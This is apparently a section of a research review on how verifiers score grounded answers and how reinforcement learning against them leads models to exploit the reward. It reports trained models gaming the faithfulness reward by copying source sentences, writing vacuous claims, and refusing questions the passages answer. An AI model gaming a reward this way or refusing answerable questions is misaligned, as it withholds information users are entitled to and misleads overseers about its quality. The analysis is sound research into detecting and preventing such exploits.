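Verifiers grew out of research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has 392,702 examples. McCoy and colleagues found that when the claim uses only words from the source, the source entails the claim in 2,158 examples and does not in 261. A model trained on this data can therefore do well by accepting any claim whose words all occur in the source.

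To make that shortcut useless, the training data needs both supported and unsupported claims at every level of similarity to the source. The table shows four invented claims about the earlier asthma trial sentence, which said that the new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 31% over twelve months.

| | Source's wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 31% over twelve months." | "Severe attacks fell by almost a third in a year with the new inhaler." |
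| Unsupported | "The new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 13% over twelve months." | "Patients who used the inhaler for a year needed fewer hospital visits." |

Ordinary data has many examples that belong in the top left and bottom right cells. Researchers add reworded supported claims to fill the top right and near-misses to fill the bottom left. Near-misses keep the source's wording but change a number, a negation or who did what to whom.

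### From HANS to MiniCheck

McCoy and colleagues created the HANS test set to check whether models used shared words as a shortcut. They generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. A model that accepts any claim built from the source's words is right on half of the templates and wrong on the rest.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then among the best, were nearly always right when the source entailed the claim. When the source did not entail the claim, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT failed every example that swapped subject and object. Crowdworkers also made errors, but about equally often on entailed and non-entailed claims.

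The researchers then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data. BERT did very well on HANS afterwards, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement carried over to sentences of a different kind.

But training on near-misses can also make a model too quick to reject claims. In one run, McCoy and colleagues left true claims based on passive sentences ("The lawyer was advised by the actor") out of the training data but kept false claims based on similar sentences. BERT then rejected every true claim of this type in the test, probably because it had learned to treat claims with a passive source as unsupported.

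*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applied the same idea to paraphrases. The dataset has 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, and the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs by swapping words and by back translation (translating a sentence into another language and back). According to *ParaFusion* (2024), a later paraphrase dataset, back translation supplied pairs with the same meaning but a different word order. Human raters then judged the pairs. Existing models scored below 40% on PAWS, and adding PAWS to their training data raised this to 85%.

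PAWS has no paraphrases that share few words with the original. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers these by looking for pairs that have the same meaning but overlap as little as possible.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used real Wikipedia edits to change the evidence while keeping the claim the same. Annotators looked at 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they wrote one claim that only the old version supported and, where possible, another that only the new version supported.

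For example, one edit changed the total sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old version supports the claim that Toyota sold fewer than 5 million of them, and the new version refutes it. The claim shares almost the same words with both versions, so counting shared words can't give the right answer for both. Schuster and colleagues also told annotators to avoid copying phrases and figures where possible, so that supported claims would not overlap with their evidence more than refuted ones.

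The full VitaminC dataset has 325,724 pairs from real edits and 163,180 from edits that annotators invented. Adding it to the training data made two models more likely to change their verdict when the evidence changed. A small model trained on FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset, did so in 56% of cases, and in 86% after VitaminC was added. For a larger model, the rate rose from 65% to 91%. The larger model's accuracy on claims written to fool FEVER models also rose, from 72.6% to 80.9%, while its accuracy on FEVER itself fell by 0.4 points.

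Training on one kind of near-miss doesn't always help with another. Schuster and colleagues tested whether a model trained on PAWS could tell factual edits from rewording. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, it scored 72.2, about the same as the 71.3 from a simple count of how much text had changed. A model trained on VitaminC scored 92.0. Schuster and colleagues suggest that real edits differ from the swapped names in PAWS.

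Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, used language models to write the training data. Half of it starts from claims written by people:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the missing sentence was needed, this document does not support the claim.

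The other half starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The method then removes sentences from the text one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

This produced only 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues combined them with 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset to train MiniCheck, a verifier with 770 million parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. Over ten datasets, MiniCheck reached 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, an earlier verifier trained on 4.7 million examples. Without the 14,000 new examples, MiniCheck's score fell to 59.9%.

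MiniCheck's data targets claims that combine several facts rather than differences in wording. It should still discourage word matching, because no single sentence in the supporting document states the whole fact, and the unsupporting document lacks only one piece of it. However, when three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, they found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

### Do newer verifiers still prefer the source's wording?

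Two of Pham and colleagues' verifiers, including the one used in training, come from the MiniCheck family. Both accepted authored sentences more often the closer the sentences stayed to the source. But the close and distant sentences make different claims, and the distant ones may contain more errors, so this pattern doesn't prove a bias.

A fair test of whether a verifier favors copying would use the same claim in two wordings. Pham and colleagues ran such a test on the two prompted judges that compared whole answers in their evaluation. They used 404 pairs, each giving the same content once as a sentence from the passage and once in a model's own words. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. Gemma-4-31B chose the copied version 47.2% of the time, so it had almost no preference, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B chose it 62.9% of the time.

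Recent work on attribution confirms that claims in new words are harder to check. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* compared how often a language model and a keyword search found the passage that supports an answer. Both found it 88.6% of the time in the half of the examples with the most shared words. In the other half, the language model found it 64% of the time and the keyword search 49%. The paper's verifier gave supported claims an average probability of 0.83 and refuted ones 0.50, which is high for passages that contradict the claim, though the paper calls the separation clean. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), on checking biomedical claims, reports overlap scores only as a secondary measure, because they don't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an invented sentence that uses the same terms.

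*SEVA*'s false rejection of the emissions claim is a newer version of BERT's problem with passive sentences. *SEVA* attributes this to the verifier's training reward, which gave more credit for naming a specific error than for finding a claim supported, so the verifier tended to reject claims in doubtful cases. Such a verifier is good at detecting near-misses, but using it as a reward would push an agent back towards the source's exact words.

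### How much of the support gap is verifier error?

The support gap comes partly from verifier error, which better training can reduce, and partly from a real difference in accuracy, which would remain even with a perfect verifier.

Let e be the share of sentences that are truly unsupported, α the share of supported sentences that the verifier rejects, and β the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts. The support rate that the verifier reports is

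s = (1 − e)(1 − α) + eβ

A perfect verifier has α = β = 0, so s = 1 − e. At the human error rates on RAGTruth, 12.2% for authored sentences and 1.9% for copied ones, it would report

s_c − s_a = 0.981 − 0.878 = 0.103

The reward would still pay for copying, by nearly as much as in the earlier examples with a gap of 0.11.

Less obviously, a more accurate verifier can make copying pay more. Suppose a verifier's errors don't depend on wording, so that α and β are the same for copied and authored sentences. The gap is then

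(e_a − e_c)(1 − α − β)

where e_a and e_c are the true error rates of authored and copied sentences. Random mistakes hide part of the real difference. Pham and colleagues' training verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on RAGTruth, which makes 1 − α − β equal to 0.5. If none of its errors depended on wording, the gap would be about 5 points, and replacing it with a perfect verifier would double the reward for copying.

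Real verifiers probably make both kinds of mistake. The next table combines RAGTruth's human error rates with invented verifier error rates to show the effect of each kind of training. The first four verifiers all reject 2% of supported copies.

| Verifier | Supported authored sentences rejected (%) | Unsupported sentences accepted (%) | Support gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against new wording | 10 | 40 | 13.0 |
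| After training on paraphrases | 2 | 40 | 6.0 |
| After training on near-misses | 10 | 10 | 16.1 |
| After training on both | 2 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |

Training on paraphrases stops the verifier from rejecting accurate sentences in the agent's own words, which narrows the gap in support rate between those sentences and copied ones. Training on near-miss claims widens the gap, because the verifier catches more unsupported sentences and most of those are in the agent's own words. Whether the two together raise or lower the reward for copying depends on whether the verifier originally rejected more accurate sentences or accepted more unsupported ones.

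Existing verifiers may be too lenient with authored sentences on hard questions. On ELI5, Pham and colleagues' annotators found that 33.2% of a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences were unsupported, while the training verifier had rejected only 24.3% of the model's authored sentences. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers, but it suggests that a better verifier might find a larger gap on ELI5.

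### The gaps under three verifiers

Pham and colleagues measured the gap with their training verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and two others that they did not use in training. On average across the four models, the training verifier rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| | Training verifier | MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | AlignScore |
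|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 13.7 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| RAGTruth | 5.7 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| ClapNQ | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| ELI5 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 9.6 |

MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejected a larger share of authored sentences than of copied ones for every model and dataset. AlignScore did the same except for Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth, where it rejected 6.2% of authored sentences and 6.7% of copied ones.

The size of the gap depends on the verifier, since AlignScore's gap on ELI5 is less than half the size of the other two. A smaller gap could mean that the verifier is less biased or that it misses more errors. AlignScore had the lower balanced accuracy in Tang and colleagues' tests, so the second explanation is at least possible.

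Subtracting the human gap of 10.3 points from these figures would not isolate verifier error, because the human labels are for answers that came with the RAGTruth dataset, while the verifiers scored new answers from Qwen and Llama models. On RAGTruth's questions, the gaps were below 10.3 points for all three verifiers, so the subtraction would give a negative error. Separating verifier error from the gap that human labels would show requires human labels for the same sentences the verifiers scored.

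Part of the human gap may come from easier questions rather than from copying itself. But a perfect verifier would still give copied sentences more credit on average, which is enough to favor copying during training.

### What a better verifier does improve

A verifier biased against new wording sometimes gives less than full credit to an agent that states a finding correctly in new words, so the agent's safest response is to stay close to the source. Training the verifier on paraphrases would weaken this incentive, even for an agent that swaps a few words to avoid an overlap penalty. It wouldn't remove the incentive entirely if close paraphrases are in fact more accurate.

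Training on near-misses protects the reader from a different fault, where a claim keeps most of the source's words but changes its meaning. An agent might change "reduced" to "raised", swap two drugs in a comparison or cut "found no evidence that" from the start of a sentence. A verifier that relies on shared words would reward all three. These errors are especially serious because the sentence still looks like its source, so a reader checking quickly may miss the change.

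A better verifier would also make other countermeasures more reliable. If a reward gives no credit for copied sentences, all the remaining credit depends on the verifier's accuracy on sentences the agent wrote itself, where current verifiers are least accurate.

### Training a model against such a verifier

Pham and colleagues partly tested this when they trained models with a verifier from the MiniCheck family and measured copying. Qwen3.5-9B still learned to copy under plain GRPO, so a verifier much better than the early entailment models did not prevent the exploit.

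The separate MiniCheck-Flan-T5 verifier accepted 96.1% of the trained model's authored sentences on ASQA, up from 82.5% before training. But most of the trained model's answers no longer had any authored sentences, so the higher rate describes only the few that remained and is not clear evidence of improvement.

The experiments used the same verifier for every reward, so they can't show how much copying would change with one trained on more paraphrases or near-misses. Such training wouldn't stop vacuous claims from passing, because even a perfect verifier would have to accept Llama-3.1-8B's "A film was made." whenever the passages are about a film.

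## Do the defences only move the exploit elsewhere?

A model that no longer gains from copying can still score well in other ways. Pham and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty or a copy penalty only causes displacement, where closing one way of exploiting a reward increases the use of another. Their results show this clearly for one model but are more mixed for the other three.

### The comparison

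Pham and colleagues trained four models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two sets and on three that it had not trained on: ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, a collection of questions from experts. This gives 20 combinations of model and question set. Three training signals served as baselines:

- the faithfulness reward with a KL penalty;
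- the same reward minus λ times the copy share;
- a sentence reward, which gives each supported sentence a credit of 1 and compares it with all the other sentences sampled for the question.

A model takes a shortcut on a question set if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate rises more than 3 percentage points above the untrained model's, or if its answers fall below 85% of the untrained model's length. The vacuous share is the fraction of supported authored sentences that the question alone also supports. An answer counts as a refusal only if every sentence in it declines to answer.

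The next table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, including two DPO runs. All columns except words are percentages.

| | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
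| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

The KL penalty kept copying at its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter. The copy penalty reduced copying by more than two-thirds, but the model declined to answer almost two in three questions. Its reward was still higher than before training, although its answers contained fewer than half as many of the correct short answers.

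In one ELI5 question, a user asked what Linux is, what it does and why it is popular. The passages described it as a secure, fast and reliable operating system much like UNIX. The model trained with the copy penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

The vacuous sentences and the refusals in this run are probably mostly the same sentences. On each of the five question sets, the copy-penalty model's vacuous share is within 7 percentage points of its refusal rate, and on ELI5 the two are 95.2% and 95.4%. The verifier seems to accept a statement that the passages lack the answer, whether it is given the passages or only the question. Counting vacuous sentences and refusals as separate shortcuts would overstate how many ways the model avoids the penalty.

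DPO increased copying in both runs but did not lead to more refusals. In the matched run, refusals and the vacuous share did not change, and answers were about a fifth shorter. Pham and colleagues trained only Qwen3.5-9B with DPO, so these results may not hold for other models.

### Results on all four models

The conclusion about displacement depends heavily on the model. The next table gives averages over the five question sets, except for exact match, which is for ASQA only. "Own supported sentences" is the number of authored sentences per answer that MiniCheck-Flan-T5 classifies as supported.

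| | Copy share (%) | Words | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Own supported sentences | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B**, before training | 28.1 | 97 | 27.9 | 4.9 | 2.17 | 45.5 |
| KL penalty | 27.2 | 83 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 2.03 | 41.8 |
| Copy penalty | 6.2 | 29 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 1.22 | 20.2 |
| Sentence reward | 30.9 | 92 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 2.16 | 44.2 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B**, before training | 29.8 | 104 | 26.3 | 5.3 | 2.16 | 46.2 |
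| KL penalty | 22.7 | 59 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 1.59 | 36.2 |
| Copy penalty | 19.7 | 86 | 36.3 | 28.1 | 2.30 | 36.3 |
| Sentence reward | 32.9 | 108 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 2.42 | 46.4 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before training | 38.0 | 50 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 1.06 | 35.1 |
| KL penalty | 41.3 | 49 | 25.5 | 4.0 | 1.10 | 34.5 |
| Copy penalty | 15.5 | 40 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 1.41 | 28.2 |
| Sentence reward | 42.6 | 50 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 1.04 | 34.3 |
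| **Llama-3.2-3B**, before training | 40.3 | 53 | 20.1 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 34.7 |
| KL penalty | 49.4 | 51 | 20.5 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 32.4 |
| Copy penalty | 18.9 | 38 | 28.3 | 7.5 | 1.23 | 25.8 |
| Sentence reward | 49.8 | 52 | 17.4 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 33.0 |

By Pham and colleagues' rule, the models took a shortcut in 55 of the 60 results for the three baselines: 17 of 20 with the KL penalty and 19 of 20 with each of the others. But many of the rises counted as shortcuts are small. If the margin is 5 points instead of 3, the total drops to 43, and at 10 points it drops to 29. On RAGTruth, which has 150 test questions, a rise in Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 0.7% to 4.0%, or from one refusal to six, counted as a shortcut.

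The rule also counts failures to close the original exploit together with cases where the exploit moved elsewhere. With the sentence reward, the models copied more than before training in all 20 combinations, by a median of 3.8 points. The Llama models also copied more than before training with the KL penalty. Training did not close the original exploit in these cases, so they don't show that it moved elsewhere.

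The copy penalty is the best test of whether a defence moves the exploit elsewhere, because it reduced copying in every combination. On Qwen3.5-9B, refusals replaced the copying. The Llama models mostly wrote less. Llama-3.1-8B's answers on ASQA fell from 24 words to 14, and its exact match on the same questions fell by 7 points, so readers lost information. But the penalty partly succeeded on both Llama models, which wrote about a third more supported sentences of their own per answer. Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsupported authored sentences also fell, from 17.9% to 12.2%.

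### What can be attributed to the copy penalty?

The copy-penalty runs also used the KL penalty. Pham and colleagues used a KL weight of β = 0.04 for every method in the four-model comparison and set it to zero only in the plain GRPO runs. The effect of the copy penalty is therefore the difference between the second and third rows for each model in the table, not the difference from the untrained model.

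On Qwen3.5-9B, the KL penalty alone gave an average refusal rate of 23.3%, and adding the copy penalty raised it to 79.7%. On Qwen3.5-4B, adding the copy penalty lowered refusals from 43.9% to 28.1%. Answers were also longer, and the model wrote 2.30 supported sentences of its own per answer instead of 1.59. Comparing the 4B model only with its untrained version would make the copy penalty seem responsible for refusals that were more frequent with the KL penalty alone.

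On the Llama models, adding the copy penalty raised refusals by 3 to 4 points and shortened answers by 10 to 13 words. The drop in exact match on ASQA, about 6 to 7 points, also comes from the copy penalty, because the KL penalty alone had lowered exact match by at most 2.3 points.

The strength of the penalty, λ, does not explain these differences. Qwen3.5-9B had the smallest λ and refused by far the most, while Llama-3.2-3B had the largest and refused only 7.5% of the time. A smaller λ might have led Qwen3.5-9B to refuse less and still reduced copying, but Pham and colleagues tried only one value per model.

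Pham and colleagues expect no benefit from a larger λ, and they argue that a stronger KL penalty would reduce both the shortcut and the gain in reward. Neither point rules out an intermediate setting where a model copies much less and refuses only slightly more.

Each baseline was also trained only once per model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which tested rewards for faithful reasoning, repeating one reward with three random seeds produced more variation than switching between rewards. The 16-point difference on Qwen3.5-4B could therefore be partly chance. The 56-point rise on Qwen3.5-9B is harder to attribute to chance. Refusals on ASQA had already reached 69.3% three-quarters of the way through training, so the rise was not a sudden failure at the end. But the five question sets all test the same trained model, so their agreement can't replace a second run.

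The available evidence therefore supports only the claim that adding this penalty to a faithfulness reward can cause mass refusal. It doesn't show how often this happens.

### What the changes cost readers

Two judge models, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge chose it both times. Any other result was a tie, worth half a win, so a score of 50% means equal quality. The judges were instructed to count a refusal as correct only if the passages lacked the answer. Gemma also counted how many of the reference answer's key points each answer conveyed. The table shows averages over the question sets and models.

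| | Reward (%) | Win rate, Gemma (%) | Win rate, Mistral (%) | Reference points covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.5 | – | – | 45.0 |
| KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Copy penalty | 90.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 45.1 |

All three rewards rose by 7 to 9 points, but neither judge preferred any of the trained models to the untrained ones. The sentence reward came closest. It made the models' own sentences more reliable with little loss of quality, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't mind some extra copying.

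The copy penalty did worst with both judges. Mistral's bias toward copied wording may have slightly lowered the penalty's score. The average also includes Qwen3.5-9B's many refusals, so it probably understates how the judges would rate the Llama models alone.

Refusing is the right response when the passages do not answer the question, and Gemma classified 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals as such cases. With the copy penalty, 47.2% of refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. The refusal rates imply that Qwen3.5-9B produced about 78% of the refusals with the penalty, so the 47.2% figure also mainly describes one model.

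### Why a penalty can lead to refusals

A faithfulness reward can give near-maximum scores to copied answers, vacuous answers and refusals. Penalizing one of these changes which answers in a group score above average, but it does not make a real answer easier to write.

Take ASQA's support rates from earlier, 0.96 for copied sentences and 0.85 for authored ones, and Qwen3.5-9B's λ of 0.071. Suppose the verifier accepts every refusal. The expected rewards are then:

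| | Without copy penalty | With copy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the model's own words | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fully copied answer | 0.96 | 0.96 − 0.071 = 0.89 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Like the vacuous answer in the earlier example, the refusal scores highest with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, answers with more copying score above average in most groups, and GRPO reinforces copying long before refusals become common. The penalty removes most of this competing incentive by making copied and authored answers score nearly the same, so even a small lead can give a refusal a large advantage.

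The KL penalty affects this in a different way. For a reward R and a KL weight β, the policy with the best balance of the two gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p_start(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p_start is the probability under the untrained model. At β = 0.04, an answer that scores 1.00 instead of 0.85 gains a factor of exp(0.15/0.04), or about 43. If refusals begin at 6% and every other answer scores 0.85, the best policy refuses about 73% of the time. A short training run need not get that far, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the effective strength of β. But the formula shows that a KL penalty gives little protection against a fault that the untrained model already has.

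The KL penalty protects much better against faults that the untrained model almost never shows. A template such as "A film was made." remains rare even after its probability rises 43-fold. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ASQA, where the penalty mostly prevented the exploit instead of moving it. Plain GRPO had led to vacuous sentences, but with the KL penalty the vacuous share rose by only one point, and exact match was 34.5%, nearly the same as before training.

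The formula can't explain why the Qwen models refused more under the KL penalty and the Llama models did not, since all four began with average refusal rates between 4% and 6%. The difference may arise because the two families word their refusals differently and the verifier accepts one wording more often.

### Displacement under other factuality rewards

Similar effects appear in models that answer from memory rather than from supplied passages. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on web searches. If an answer contains T claims and the search results support F of them, the basic reward is F/(T + 1). The researchers then added a small bonus for detail, log(1 + F), a bonus for relevance, or both. An answer earns the relevance bonus if a language model judges it better than the untrained model's answer. The table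 shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the answers for the win rate.

| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
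| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues added the detail bonus because a reward for precision can favor short answers. The bonus shifted the problem from saying too little to including more true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

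The relevance bonus then largely fixed the problem. Precision was less than 2 points lower than with the basic reward, and the win rate rose above 50%. Irrelevant detail returned when the researchers increased the weight of the detail bonus, so the balance between the terms mattered. In this experiment, the exploit did move elsewhere, but a better-designed reward could fix that.

An independent test did not confirm these gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods, including this one. With this method, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. Their rerun used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't refute the original result.

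Amatya and colleagues also found that 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and that answers with more of these claims earned a higher reward. They call this reward hacking. But such claims appeared in up to 46% of biographies by the other models that wrote long answers, so training on this reward does not seem to have made them more common.

Their results for another method, KnowRL, are the clearest independent case of mass refusal. KnowRL's reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If a model answers correctly with probability p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This is more than the +1 for declining only if p is above two-thirds, so the model gains by declining any question where p is lower.

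Every KnowRL run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training ended in refusals. A run that used a different learning rate and included the supervised training refused only 0.2% of the time near the end of training. The same reward therefore produced either mass refusal or almost none, depending on the rest of the setup, which is another reason for caution about Pham and colleagues' single runs. However, KnowRL rewards refusals on purpose, while a faithfulness reward does so only because the verifier accepts them.

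A third method, FAITH, reduced answers to a word or a short sentence. Its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Supervised training on short reference answers probably contributed, so the reward may not be the only cause.

### A legal model that stopped answering

The drop in answers was more striking in *Better Call Reward*, where Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted words, citations and legal jargon, and gave no credit for answering, correctly or not. The share of responses with a clear "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

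Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is an optimal policy under such a reward. The proof assumes that leaving out the answer does not change the citations, jargon or length. It shows that the reward gives the agent no reason to answer, and neither does a faithfulness reward when the verifier accepts refusals.

The experiment itself is weaker evidence. Sahoo and Shenk trained the model only once. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the software limited responses to 256 tokens, and they averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Many may have been cut off before reaching the answer, and Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned tendency to abstain.

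The reward also didn't measure support, since it counted citations without checking whether the cited cases existed. It pushed the model towards longer responses, while Pham and colleagues' penalties mostly made them shorter. *Better Call Reward* therefore shows what can happen when a reward ignores whether the model answers, but it doesn't confirm that grounding rewards cause refusals.

### When a defence closes the exploit

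Some defences work without moving the problem. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to call chemistry tools and rewarded it for making all the calls in a reference solution. The model learned to call nearly everything. It made 18.3 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the reference solutions, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. Once the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the model made about three calls per question and always finished. The paper reports that no further correction was needed.

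A reference solution specifies both what the model should do and what it should leave out, so doing too little and doing too much both lower the score. A faithfulness reward has no such reference. It penalizes unsupported sentences but not missing ones, even with a copy penalty added.

A designer can add what is missing by giving credit for content or by scoring refusals separately. Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit only for supported, informative sentences in the model's own words, and no shortcut appeared in any of the 20 combinations. *GRACE* (2026) trains the model on answerable and unanswerable questions, rewarding grounded answers to the former and refusals on the latter. It reports better results than its baselines on both correct answers and reliable refusals, but these results do not come from repeated runs.

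*GRACE* also needs the key evidence for every training question, because its reward depends on whether a refusal is justified. Developers of research agents would find this evidence hard to supply. For an open question, the answer may be on a page the agent did not find, so a refusal could accurately reflect the retrieved sources and still result from a poor search.

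## What happens when only sentences the model wrote itself earn credit?

A copy penalty lowers the reward for copying but still gives full reward to vacuous sentences and refusals that the verifier accepts. Pham and colleagues' Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC) gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it, so copied and vacuous sentences get none. ASC also gives each sentence its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer.

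### How a sentence earns credit

ASC puts each sentence through three tests:

1. Copying. If the sentence's copy share is 0.5 or more, its credit is 0.
2. Vacuity. The verifier reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the question supports the sentence, the credit is 0.
3. Support. The verifier reads the sentence with the passages and gives a probability p that they support it. The credit is then

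φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

Here κ is the verifier's threshold for support, which Pham and colleagues set to 0.5. The credit is 0 up to the threshold and rises to 1 when the verifier is certain. A sentence with p = 0.6 earns 1 − 0.511/0.693 = 0.26, and one with p = 0.9 earns 1 − 0.105/0.693 = 0.85. A yes-or-no credit would give both sentences the same amount. The curve is steepest just above the threshold, so raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.22, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.15.

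The method needs no reference answers and no penalty weight. Compared with an ordinary faithfulness reward, it adds one short verifier call for each authored sentence.

Since copied sentences earn nothing, an accurate copy earns no more than an invented claim. The model therefore never earns less by rewording a difficult sentence than by copying it, even if the reworded version will probably be wrong. Marked quotations also earn nothing, so ASC doesn't suit the medical uses for which Long and colleagues recommend copying.

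The vacuity test could also fail on yes-or-no questions. If a user asks "Does the new inhaler reduce severe attacks?", the correct answer, "The new inhaler reduces severe attacks", uses nearly the same words as the question. A verifier that relies on shared words might count the question as support for the answer.

### Comparing sentences instead of answers

Pham and colleagues checked how GRPO with the ordinary faithfulness reward would treat each sentence in the untrained models' answers. They call a sentence grounded if it would pass all three of ASC's tests. About half of the copied sentences and a third of the grounded ones were in answers that scored exactly the group's average, so GRPO would neither reinforce nor discourage them. Of the rest, it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the grounded ones. It would reinforce 58.8% of the vacuous sentences and 20.7%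 of the unsupported authored ones. GRPO can therefore teach a model to avoid unsupported claims, but it would reinforce copying a supported claim almost as often as writing one.

ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, from every answer to the same question. With μ as the mean of their credits and σ as the standard deviation, a sentence with credit r has the advantage

a = (r − μ) / σ

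(The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to prevent division by zero.) Every token in the sentence gets this advantage, and the rest of GRPO stays the same.

An invented group of two answers, with invented verifier probabilities, shows the difference. The question is "What did the trial of the new asthma inhaler find?", and the source is the earlier sentence about 412 adults with mild asthma.

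| | Type | p | GRPO advantage | ASC credit | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | | | | | |
| "The new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 31% over twelve months." | Copied | 0.99 | +1 | 0 | −0.86 |
| "A trial tested a new asthma inhaler." | Vacuous | 0.95 | +1 | 0 | −0.86 |
| "All 412 participants had a mild form of the disease." | Grounded | 0.90 | +1 | 0.85 | +1.37 |
| **Answer 2** | | | | | |
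| "Severe attacks fell by almost a third in a year with the new inhaler." | Grounded | 0.90 | −1 | 0.85 | +1.37 |
| "The inhaler worked for people with mild asthma." | Grounded | 0.60 | −1 | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| "Patients who used the inhaler for a year needed fewer hospital visits." | Unsupported | 0.20 | −1 | 0 | −0.86 |

The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1. This reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences and discourages the most useful sentence in the group, because an unsupported claim follows it.

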